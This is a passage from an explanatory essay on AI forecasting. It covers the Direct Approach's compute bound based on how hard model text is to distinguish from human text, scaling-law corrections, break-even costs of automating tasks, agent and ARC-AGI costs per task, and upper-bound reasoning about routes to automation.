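3. The judge stops on reaching 90% confidence either way. Those are odds of 9 to 1, or a score of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in one direction or the other.
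4. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten, so the average score at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76.
5. Dividing the average final score by the average gain per token gives the average number of tokens, K.

For any confidence c, the result is

K = (2c − 1) × ln(c / (1 − c)) / (L − E)

which at 90% is 1.76 / (L − E). Halving the gap doubles the amount of text the judge has to read.

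Step 5 is straightforward when tokens are independent, but words depend on the words before them. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that a long enough sample shows all of them. They acknowledge that real language doesn't meet these conditions. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the approach elegant but wonders whether the assumption holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

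Sempere also objects to step 4, which assumes that the judge's final confidence is close to the threshold. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally produce something no person would, and a single such "tell" would raise the judge's confidence far above 90%. Training loss is a poor guide to tells because it measures how well the model predicts human text, which is only weak evidence about the strangest things the model writes. Strictly, the formula gives the reading time only for text that a person wrote, because the judge's average gain per token is different for machine text and can't be calculated from the scaling law.

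Human judges are worse than perfect ones, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's score moves more slowly than a perfect judge's by a constant factor, the *slowdown*. This makes k-performance equal to the slowdown times K. The same formula applies if people notice only a fraction of the clues. For example, someone looking at a generated picture might spot an odd artifact but would miss a single wrong pixel that a perfect judge could use as evidence.

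Sempere doubts that the slowdown factor is constant, because judges who knew their own could correct for it, and because people sometimes update in the wrong direction as well as too cautiously. Barnett and Besiroglu propose settling this with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure of its source. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and for being right about 90% of the time.

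### A worked example with Chinchilla

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Limited size contributes 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 to the gap, and limited data contributes 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163. Together they contribute about 0.247, so a perfect judge needs 1.76 / 0.247 ≈ 7 tokens. The median guess at Epoch AI is that a human judge is 53 times slower, and such a judge would need about 380 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

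Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them badly. One cause was rounding the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13%. The other was that DeepMind's fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit, which also made the error margins far too narrow. Margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

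| For Chinchilla (rounded) | Published constants | Same constants, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Gap from limited data | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total gap, L − E | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Tokens for a perfect judge | 7.1 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Tokens for a judge 53 times slower | 380 | 410 | 590 |

The correction makes the same model about 1.6 times as hard to detect. Nearly all of the change comes from the data term.

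A real detector provides a rough check on whether a slowdown of 53 is reasonable. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculates that one statistical test would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine-written text while wrongly flagging 5% of human text. If a perfect judge needs about ten tokens, that detector is roughly a hundred times slower. The comparison is loose because the detector is not a person and the text it checks need not come from a model like Chinchilla.

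### From a required length to a compute requirement

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and for any amount of compute, C, one split between parameters and data gives the lowest loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, who reuse the perfect-judge argument to compare large models with cheap ones, give the loss at the best split as 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155. Combining this with the judge's formula gives

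C = (1070 × k / (1.76 × S))^(1/0.155)

where k is the required length in tokens and S is the slowdown. The exponent is about 6.5, so making the required text ten times longer raises the compute by six and a half orders of magnitude. Making the judge ten times slower lowers it by the same amount.

No one had measured either input, so Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch staff for estimates and averaged them, using the arithmetic or geometric mean as seemed appropriate. They fitted lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

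| Input | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of a human judge | 9.85 | 53 | 289 |
| Required length in tokens | 3,129 | 21,000 | 141,714 |

An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so the median calls for nearly four papers' worth of convincing text.

With the median inputs, the gap has to shrink to about 0.0044, and the formula gives roughly 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is close to the middle of Cotra's distribution, although the two methods have little in common. If the inputs are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP and the middle 90% spans about 23 orders of magnitude, even before allowing for uncertainty in the scaling law. This is no narrower than Cotra's estimate, which Barnett and Besiroglu criticise for covering more than 20 orders of magnitude. The advantage of their method is that experiments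 could measure the slowdown and test what length is needed.

Barnett initially used a shortcut in place of the staff estimates, asking how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently about 90% of the time. If it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post, the slowdown is between about 10 and 50, and the formula gives between 10³¹ and 10³⁶ FLOP for a 5,600-token paper. From this he took 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound for training transformative AI with 2022 algorithms, with a central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵. He later centred his estimate on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

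### Compute levels already passed

The same arithmetic puts about 8% of the probability below 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run when Barnett and Besiroglu were writing. That part of the distribution had to be wrong, because transformative AI had not arrived. To correct it, they assume that the chance of transformative AI arriving in any year rises smoothly with the size of training runs, and they count each year without it as evidence. This also lowers the probability of requirements slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP. Just cutting off the distribution at 10²⁵ would rule out that amount but leave slightly more as likely to be enough as before, which would be strange. They concede that they lack a principled way to make their adjustment, and a free parameter controls how far it reaches.

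Epoch AI built the distribution into an interactive model that compares it with projected compute. The model also adjusts the compute requirements, because the framework produces an upper bound rather than a central estimate. It multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². Epoch AI gives no derivation for this factor. Epoch AI thinks the bound is probably at most a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models trained to predict the next token remain the dominant approach.

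With its default settings, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI says these outputs are not its researchers' overall views. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the median was 2036 before Epoch AI revised the growth rates for spending and algorithms in October 2023. Hadshar replaced those growth rates with forecasts from a 2022 tournament and kept the compute requirement unchanged. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and to 2065 with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The model's dates therefore depend as much on the assumed trends as on the scaling law.

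### Why the result is an upper bound

A model that nobody can tell from a skilled person is at least as competent as that person. Competence doesn't require this resemblance, though. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a Go program that plays extremely well in a style no one would mistake for human. The compute needed to imitate skilled people should therefore be an upper bound on the compute needed to do the task well.

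Chess engines can also win without playing like humans. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how well 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, predicted the moves of human players. The stronger versions predicted human moves better at almost every skill level, so weakening the engine did not make it play like a weaker human, and no version was an accurate model of human play. Building an engine that plays like a human grandmaster would have been a different and probably harder problem than building one that wins.

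Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, and the slowdown is one reason the bound is soft. With a perfect judge, the median length would require about 10⁴⁶ FLOP, so assuming a human judge removes 11 orders of magnitude. That reduction is reasonable if the clues people miss are irrelevant to the work, such as a slight preference for one synonym over another, but less reasonable if they miss errors that matter. For example, a paper with invented measurements can read exactly like one with real measurements, but a model that fools its judges with invented measurements hasn't learned to do science. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time, which would help expose such a paper but should also reduce the slowdown and so raise the compute requirement.

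The formula also can't estimate the compute needed to surpass people, because the loss measures how closely a model matches what people write. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model still applies once developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, or train on model-generated text.

The supply of human text is a more immediate problem. At the median requirement, the best split of compute between model size and data requires about 3 × 10¹⁸ training tokens, which is ten million times what GPT-3 trained on and far more than people have ever written. The corrected fit reduces this to about 2 × 10¹⁶, but even then nobody could carry out the training run that the bound describes on human text alone, however much money they had.

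### How far the law has to stretch

The Chinchilla law was fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, or no more than about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The median requirement is 12 orders of magnitude higher, so small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimate. The corrected fit changed Chinchilla's own k-performance by a factor of 1.6, but it lowers the median requirement from about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 3 × 10³², a factor of more than a hundred.

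Uncertainty about E could matter more. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for it, about seven times the 0.0044 gap required under the median inputs. If the true entropy of text is 0.03 below E, perhaps because models see only a limited stretch of text at once, even an infinitely large model of this kind would leave a gap of 0.03. A perfect judge would need 59 tokens to detect that gap, and a judge 53 times slower would need about 3,100. That is the 15th percentile of the required length, so no amount of compute would be enough for most of the lengths that Epoch's staff considered necessary.

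Sempere points out that the law has several fitted constants and a freely chosen shape, which make it easier to fit to data whether or not it is right. He still considers a forecast conditional on the law remaining useful. Later work supports the law more strongly as a guide to allocating compute than as a long-range forecast. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended balance between parameters and data holds up when the analysis changes. But *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that extrapolates better in most of its tests. In one test, the new formula's error at the farthest extrapolation was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, while in another the two were nearly equal. Formulas that agree within the range of the data can diverge beyond it, and none of these tests extrapolates over anything close to 12 orders of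 magnitude.

The constants also come from internet text, while the task is scientific research. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at predicting advertisements and forum posts. Barnett and Besiroglu would prefer to fit a separate law for each task, but the measurements this requires did not exist for scientific work.

### Whether lower loss means better work

The Direct Approach makes a claim about models whose loss is almost as low as possible. Forecasters also want to know whether loss predicts performance before it gets that low, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have conflicting results.

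Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted models' scores against their loss and found that models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on a single curve.

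Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. The single curve appears in averages over groups of benchmarks, whereas Lourie and colleagues looked at tasks one at a time, as anyone forecasting a particular task must. Overall loss is also an average, and it can hide gains in particular skills. Gundlach and colleagues note that only a small share of tokens involves elementary arithmetic, so a model can learn the rules of arithmetic with hardly any change in its overall loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks.

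Some researchers get better predictions without using overall loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits accuracy directly to training compute on 12 benchmarks, using the formula −ln(accuracy) = A/C^α. Its predictions for larger models held out of the fit were off by about two percentage points on average, and were more accurate than predictions made through an intermediate measure such as loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a network trained to predict accuracy from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens, which reduced the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%. These methods are useful for planning the next model, but Krajewski and colleagues' held-out runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the runs in their fit,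 and their approach needs models that already score above chance.

Pretraining loss still matters when reinforcement learning follows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a fixed amount of reinforcement-learning compute, models with lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards. More reinforcement learning also improves a given model, so a compute requirement based only on pretraining loss will tend to be too high, as expected of an upper bound.

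A more direct check would apply the method to tasks that machines can already do at expert level, such as noughts and crosses, chess and Go, which Barnett and Besiroglu suggest. A researcher would fit a scaling law to models that imitate expert moves, calculate the compute at which a judge could no longer tell them from experts within a game, and compare that with the compute the first expert-level programs used. This would show how loose the bound is in at least three cases and replace the five-sevenths adjustment with a measurement. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

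## Estimating the cost of setting up and running AI on a task

The compute price in the bridge example, 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, is close to realistic for 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That growth raises Epoch AI's 2023 estimate to roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price, a run of 10³² FLOP, Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI, would cost about $77 trillion.

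Few firms that want to automate a single task train a model from scratch, though. Most adapt an existing one, and they pay for compute, engineers, labelled data and people to check the output. For many tasks, the other costs together are larger than the cost of compute.

### The break-even rule

Comparing a machine with a person takes six numbers:

- S, the cost of setting the system up and maintaining it over its life
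- V, the number of usable results it delivers in that time
- c, the running cost of one attempt
- q, the cost of checking one attempt
- p, the share of attempts that succeed
- W, what an employer pays for a person to do the same piece of work

The machine is cheaper if

S/V + (c + q)/p < W

Dividing by p accounts for failed attempts, which also cost money to run and check. If half the attempts succeed, each usable result takes two attempts on average. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false, since a model that misreads a dark photograph may misread it every time. The same rule holds without this assumption if a person takes over after the first failure. The average cost per job is then c + q + (1 − p)W, because a person redoes a fraction 1 − p of the jobs, and rearranging gives the same inequality.

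In the bridge example, suppose an inspector spends five hours on each bridge's footage at $80 an hour, so W is $400. Adapting an existing model costs $2 million and maintaining it costs $200,000 a year for five years, so S is $3 million. Each attempt uses $10 of compute and an hour of an engineer's time to check, which costs $80, and this early version is right 80% of the time. Before set-up, a usable result costs (10 + 80) / 0.8 = $112.50, which is $287.50 less than an inspector. The system pays for itself after about 10,400 bridges, or 2,100 a year for five years. A company that inspects 5,000 bridges a year would pay $232.50 for each, including set-up. One that inspects 1,000 a year would pay $712.50, so keeping its inspectors would be cheaper.

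### What checking costs

Of that $112.50, $100 is the cost of checking. If compute became free, the total would fall only to $100. A model that was right 99% of the time and needed no checking would reduce it to about $10.

If checking a machine's work takes a fifth of the time that doing the task would take, the machine has to succeed more than a fifth of the time to be worth using, even if it costs nothing to build or run. Success rates fall below this threshold on long tasks first. Suppose an agent completes half of all five-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong in every hour. Its success rate falls to a fifth at about 11.6 hours, and on longer tasks it is not worth using, however cheap compute becomes. If the risk of failure declines as the agent gets further into a task, this cutoff is longer.

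Checking costs little when a computer can do it, as with code that has thorough tests or a mathematical proof in a formal language, but it is expensive when an expert has to repeat much of the work. Checkers also miss errors, which adds to the cost. If one inspection in 10,000 leads to a missed crack that causes $1 million of damage, that adds an average of $100 per bridge, as much as the checking itself. Human inspectors miss cracks too, so a comparison with them should include only the difference between the two error rates.

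Published cost comparisons often leave out the cost of checking the AI's work. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates that a person's review of one research proposal costs $54.90, while a language model can compare two proposals for $0.0046. Ranking 30 proposals takes 435 comparisons, which cost about $2. Human reviews would cost $1,647, or 823 times as much. With 70 proposals the ratio drops to 346, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of proposals. If a scientist also checked each of the 30 proposals, taking a tenth of the usual reviewing time, that would add about $165 and reduce the ratio to roughly 10.

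### Measured costs per usable result

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measured c/p for ten language models. For each problem, the researchers used either the model or a qualified expert, whichever was cheaper, and assumed the expert was almost always right. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, with the expert as a fallback, Llama cost $15.33 per problem and o1 cost $2.85, presumably because Llama failed so often that most problems went to the expert. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more overall. The paper also found that common techniques for improving a model's answers, such as asking repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer, rarely raised accuracy enough to justify the expense.

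*AutoDataBench* (2026) tested agents that write training tasks for other AI models. Including the cost of rejected work, a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. Two agents with almost equal quality scores differed in cost by a factor of 2.3. Giving one of them more time raised its spending and output by about the same proportion, so its cost per usable task stayed at around $12.

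*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kind of tasks people are paid to do in online experiments. The two most accurate models were right 82.5% of the time at just under $0.25 per task, and another was right 78% of the time at $0.03. Paying for the more accurate models makes sense only if a wrong answer costs more than about $5, because the extra $0.22 per task raises the chance of a correct answer by 4.5 percentage points. All of these prices were well below what people earn for the same tasks. They exclude the cost of connecting a model to a firm's records and routines, which belongs in S.

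### Computer vision and the cost of set-up

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed estimate of how much work is worth automating once set-up costs are included. Earlier studies had counted the tasks that AI could plausibly do, a measure economists call *exposure*. Svanberg and colleagues asked which of those tasks an employer would save money by automating. They studied computer vision because its costs were better understood than those of language models.

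One example is a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but this would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The system might be worth its cost for a large industrial bakery. The *minimum viable scale* is the size at which the savings equal the system's cost.

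Svanberg and colleagues modelled the cost of a system that matches a competent worker's accuracy and lasts five years. It has four parts:

- *Engineering.* Building the system costs $1,765,000 and maintaining it costs $242,840 a year. Both figures come from a case study of a single forecasting project.
- *Data.* The number of labelled examples depends on how accurate the system has to be and how complex the task is. Their formula implies that halving the error rate takes about 300 times as many examples.
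- *Training compute.* This follows from the number of examples. The developer adapts a network of 144 million parameters and retrains it every year.
- *Running compute.* A rented chip costs $0.34 an hour. They assume one chip-hour for each hour of human work, which is a deliberate overestimate, since the chip could classify about 50 million images in that time.

To find the accuracy each task requires, they surveyed people who knew the work, averaging nine responses per task. They discounted future costs and savings by 5% a year.

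On these figures, engineering costs about $2.9 million over five years, so a bakery paying the example's wages would need around 220 bakers to break even, before paying for any data. In US businesses outside farming, 414 vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay. Employers would save money by automating the tasks behind 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay. Most people work in firms where almost none of the vision work is worth automating, and even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

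Compute hardly affects these results. Changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the share above 33%, and the assumptions about accuracy, data and engineering had the most effect. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data and compute and only a small engineering team, the share rose only to 49%. A forecast based on compute alone would have predicted that most of this work would be automated years too early.

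They then simulated two ways the share could grow. The first is falling costs. If the total cost of a system halved every year, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Each further increase in the share requires another large proportional cut in cost, because the remaining work is spread across smaller and smaller employers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, adds that data or staff costs become the bottleneck if they fall more slowly than compute costs.

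The second is sharing one system among many employers. If one system did a given task for every employer in the country, 88% of vision work would be worth automating at the costs of the time. Most of the gain would come from sharing within an industry. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because salespeople would have to persuade thousands of firms, many firms would be unwilling to share their data, and a system trained on X-rays of broken bones may not work on ultrasound scans for cancer.

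The estimate has weaknesses beyond the single engineering case. About 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, where the researchers had no cost data and had to extrapolate. They also considered only systems that replace a person on the whole task.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, lets each firm choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the rest of the work to people. Early gains in accuracy cost far less than the final ones, so automating only part of a task is often the cheapest option. With a modest amount of training, a system can replace about 80% of the labour in a task with two possible answers, but only 35% in a task with 500. Airport security screeners, whose tasks have few categories, could hand over about 24% of their work, nearly all of their vision work. Zoologists who identify species spend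 13% of their time on vision tasks, and less than half of that is worth automating.

| Share of vision work worth automating | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Of which fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| One system for the whole economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

It seems odd that the first figure is lower when partial automation is allowed, but this is probably partly because the follow-up counts more work as vision work. Li and colleagues estimate that work worth automating across the whole economy accounts for just under 4% of all pay, and 10.8% of that is again about 0.4% of all pay.

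They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Their figures support this only where firms build separate systems. When firms share a system, nearly all of the work is fully automated. General-purpose models sold over the internet are shared systems, at least for tasks they can do without customisation. Svanberg and colleagues expected language work to need less customisation than vision, and Kelly and colleagues found that most of the top models' mistakes were visual, which suggests that the difference persists.

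### What an hour of agent work costs

For a general-purpose agent, the set-up cost can be close to zero, and the running cost matters more. The research group METR measures agents' time horizons, which are the lengths of the tasks they can complete, usually at a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. These horizons have grown exponentially. If the cost of running the agents has grown even faster, the trend will show that agents can do some tasks well before it is affordable to use them.

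In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure this from a METR chart. The chart shows how several models' time horizons grow as METR allows more spending per task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, where an hour means work that takes a person an hour. Each model has a *sweet spot*, where this cost is lowest. Beyond it, more spending extends the horizon less and less. Ord defined the *saturation point* as the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

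A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at best. At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more on tasks near the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5 rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so if the failures are worthless, an hour of usable work costs double these figures.

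Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will fall further behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, that he had not plotted costs against release dates, and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of the older o1, which may have made those models look several times too expensive.

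A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it selected completed tasks close to the model's time horizon and divided the cost of each run by the cost of having a person do the task. The median ratio for recent models was about 3%, with no upward trend across models. Limiting spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress, and the horizon still doubled about every three months.

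Ord measures the budget an agent needs to reach a given horizon, while the reply measures the cost of a typical success. Ord's budget is higher because it must cover the most expensive successes that push the horizon up. For GPT-5, successful tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of more than $10 per task.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Ten tasks would each take a person two hours, or $240 at $120 an hour. An agent solves five of them for $2 each and a sixth for $90, and fails at the other four however much it spends. With a spending limit of $100 per task, a firm pays $500 for six solved tasks, or $83 each. With a limit of $5, it pays $35 for five, or $7 each. Ord's method would use the $100 limit and the reply's method would use the $2 median, but the break-even rule requires the cost per solved task,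 which is $83 or $7 depending on the limit.

The reply comes closer to the right measure for estimating when a task becomes cost-effective, because firms can set a low limit and give the remaining tasks to people. However, models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks, so 3% is probably too low for a representative workload. Including the failed runs raised the figure noticeably for o1 and o3. The reply also had to estimate costs from total token counts and average prices. Neither analysis includes the cost of checking the models' work.

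Total spending per task can still rise steeply without making agents less competitive. If the horizon doubles every three months, tasks at the horizon become 16 times as long in a year, so their cost can also rise 16-fold and remain the same fraction of what a human would be paid to do them.

### How fast the price of a fixed result falls

Ord's comparison uses each model's cost when it was new. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to a related essay of his, points out that the same result soon becomes much cheaper. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. The cost fell less than the token count because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but it still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at a yearly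 rate.

Estimates of the general rate vary widely because they measure different things:

| What is held fixed | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| A typical token, whatever the model | About 4-fold |
| A token from a model that reaches a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| A whole test run at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |

The first row comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which found that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. This understates progress because the cheaper 2026 models are also better. The second row is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which found that the price per token of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. This tends to overstate progress because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer.

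Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a test. They found that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 (third row). Of the three estimates, this one suits the break-even rule best because it is based on the cost of an attempt. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. On science questions, the yearly fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest.

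Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the improvement on the science questions was associated with higher spending per run. The first system that can do a task may be far too expensive to use, but if it costs 100 times too much and its price falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, it will become affordable in two to three years.

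Epoch AI gives reasons the fall could slow. Models may need some minimum size to work well as agents, and small models trained to imitate large ones are more brittle and may look better on tests than in use. Cheaper compute also leaves the other terms in the rule unchanged. If the running cost in the bridge example fell 7-fold a year, it would drop from $10 to $0.20 in two years, but the cost of a usable result would fall only from $112.50 to about $100.

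### The ARC Prize's record of cost per task

The nonprofit ARC Prize has published costs alongside scores for its ARC-AGI tests since 2024. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, from December 2024, reports that an early version of o3 cost $27 per puzzle in its low-compute mode, while paying a person to solve one would cost about $5. ARC Prize advised readers to expect AI to become competitive with people fairly soon.

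That took less than a year. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 solved almost two-thirds of the puzzles at $0.51 each in 2025. Aigazine reports that its successor, GPT-5.1, came within three percentage points of the early o3's score for $0.67 per puzzle. The last column of the table below shows the cost per puzzle divided by the score. The ARC-AGI-2 results for December 2025 come from ARC Prize's review of 2025.

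| Test and date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | Early o3, low compute | 75.7% | $27 or $200 | $36 or $264 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 | $0.78 |
| ARC-AGI-1, late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 72.8% | $0.67 | $0.93 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% | $0.73 | $7.37 |
| ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
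| ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | System built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 | $56 |

The early o3 has two prices because the leaderboard later listed the run at $200 per puzzle instead of $27. OpenAI never sold that version, so any price for it is an estimate. Over the following year, the price fell either 40-fold from $27 or 300-fold from $200. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, celebrated the larger number, but even a 40-fold fall is faster than Gundlach and colleagues' general rate.

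High scores on a new test are expensive again at first. On ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, raising the score from 24% to 54% multiplied the cost per puzzle by 150. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, and the best models scored below 1% when it came out. R&D World reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made what ARC Prize called a step-function change, at a cost of $26,098 for the standard run, or $18,817 with software that managed the model's context. These are totals for the whole test, so they can't be compared directly with the costs per puzzle.

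In the cheaper run, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes this *action efficiency* from cost efficiency, which concerns the computing used. An agent can take few actions and still use a lot of computing on each one. In the break-even rule, action efficiency matters only when the actions cost money or take time, as they would for a drone flying over a bridge.

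### What heavy users spend

Spending on AI has not fallen with its price. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. An eight-hour day of software engineering costs $960 at the $120 an hour in METR's chart, so an outside customer would pay two and a half times as much for that AI as for another engineer. OpenAI's own cost could be much lower, since list prices include whatever margin it charges.

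This $2,400 a day comes on top of the researcher's salary and pays for experiments, coding and monitoring that might not otherwise have been done, so it doesn't show that AI can do the researcher's job for that price. For such work, the W in the break-even rule is the value of getting the results, or of getting them sooner, which a company racing its competitors may put far above anyone's wage.

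## When an estimate for one route is an upper bound

In the bridge example, training a large video network costs $1 billion. A smaller network that only looks for cracks may do the same inspections for a few million dollars. But if the video network works, nobody has to pay more than $1 billion, whether or not anyone finds a cheaper method. Forecasters reason the same way about human-level AI, where the costs are far larger and it is less clear that the method would work.

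### The argument in numbers

Give each route a full cost, C₁, C₂ and so on, and count a route that never works as infinitely expensive. The cost of automating the task, C, is the smallest of these over all routes, including ones that nobody has thought of:

C = min(C₁, C₂, C₃, …)

C is the lowest cost among the routes that work, so the cost of any one of them is an upper bound on C. A forecaster can therefore bound C by estimating the cost of one such route, without predicting which route developers will take.

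Usually the forecaster knows neither whether the route works nor exactly what it costs. Let w be the probability that it works, and F(x) the probability that it costs at most x if it does. A budget of x is enough whenever the route works and costs no more than x, so

P(C ≤ x) ≥ w × F(x)

Suppose the engineers give the video network a 70% chance of ever reaching the required accuracy. If it does, they expect it to cost about $1 billion, with a 10% chance of less than $100 million and a 10% chance of more than $10 billion.

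| Budget | F(x) | Minimum chance that the budget is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 7% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 35% |
| $10 billion | 90% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

The last column never rises above 70%, because more money doesn't help if the method fails. If the costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the column passes 50% at about $2.8 billion, so the median cost of automating bridge inspection is at most that. If w were below 50%, the column wouldn't reach 50% at any budget, and the estimate would put no upper limit on the median.

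These probabilities are minimums. The probability at $1 billion is at least 35%, and cheaper routes could raise it by any amount. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* describes someone who overlooked this kind of limit. In about 2006, that person added up the computation that evolution had used to produce the human brain, got roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was not coming any time soon. The estimate covered one very inefficient method, so it was weak evidence about how much compute the most efficient method would need.

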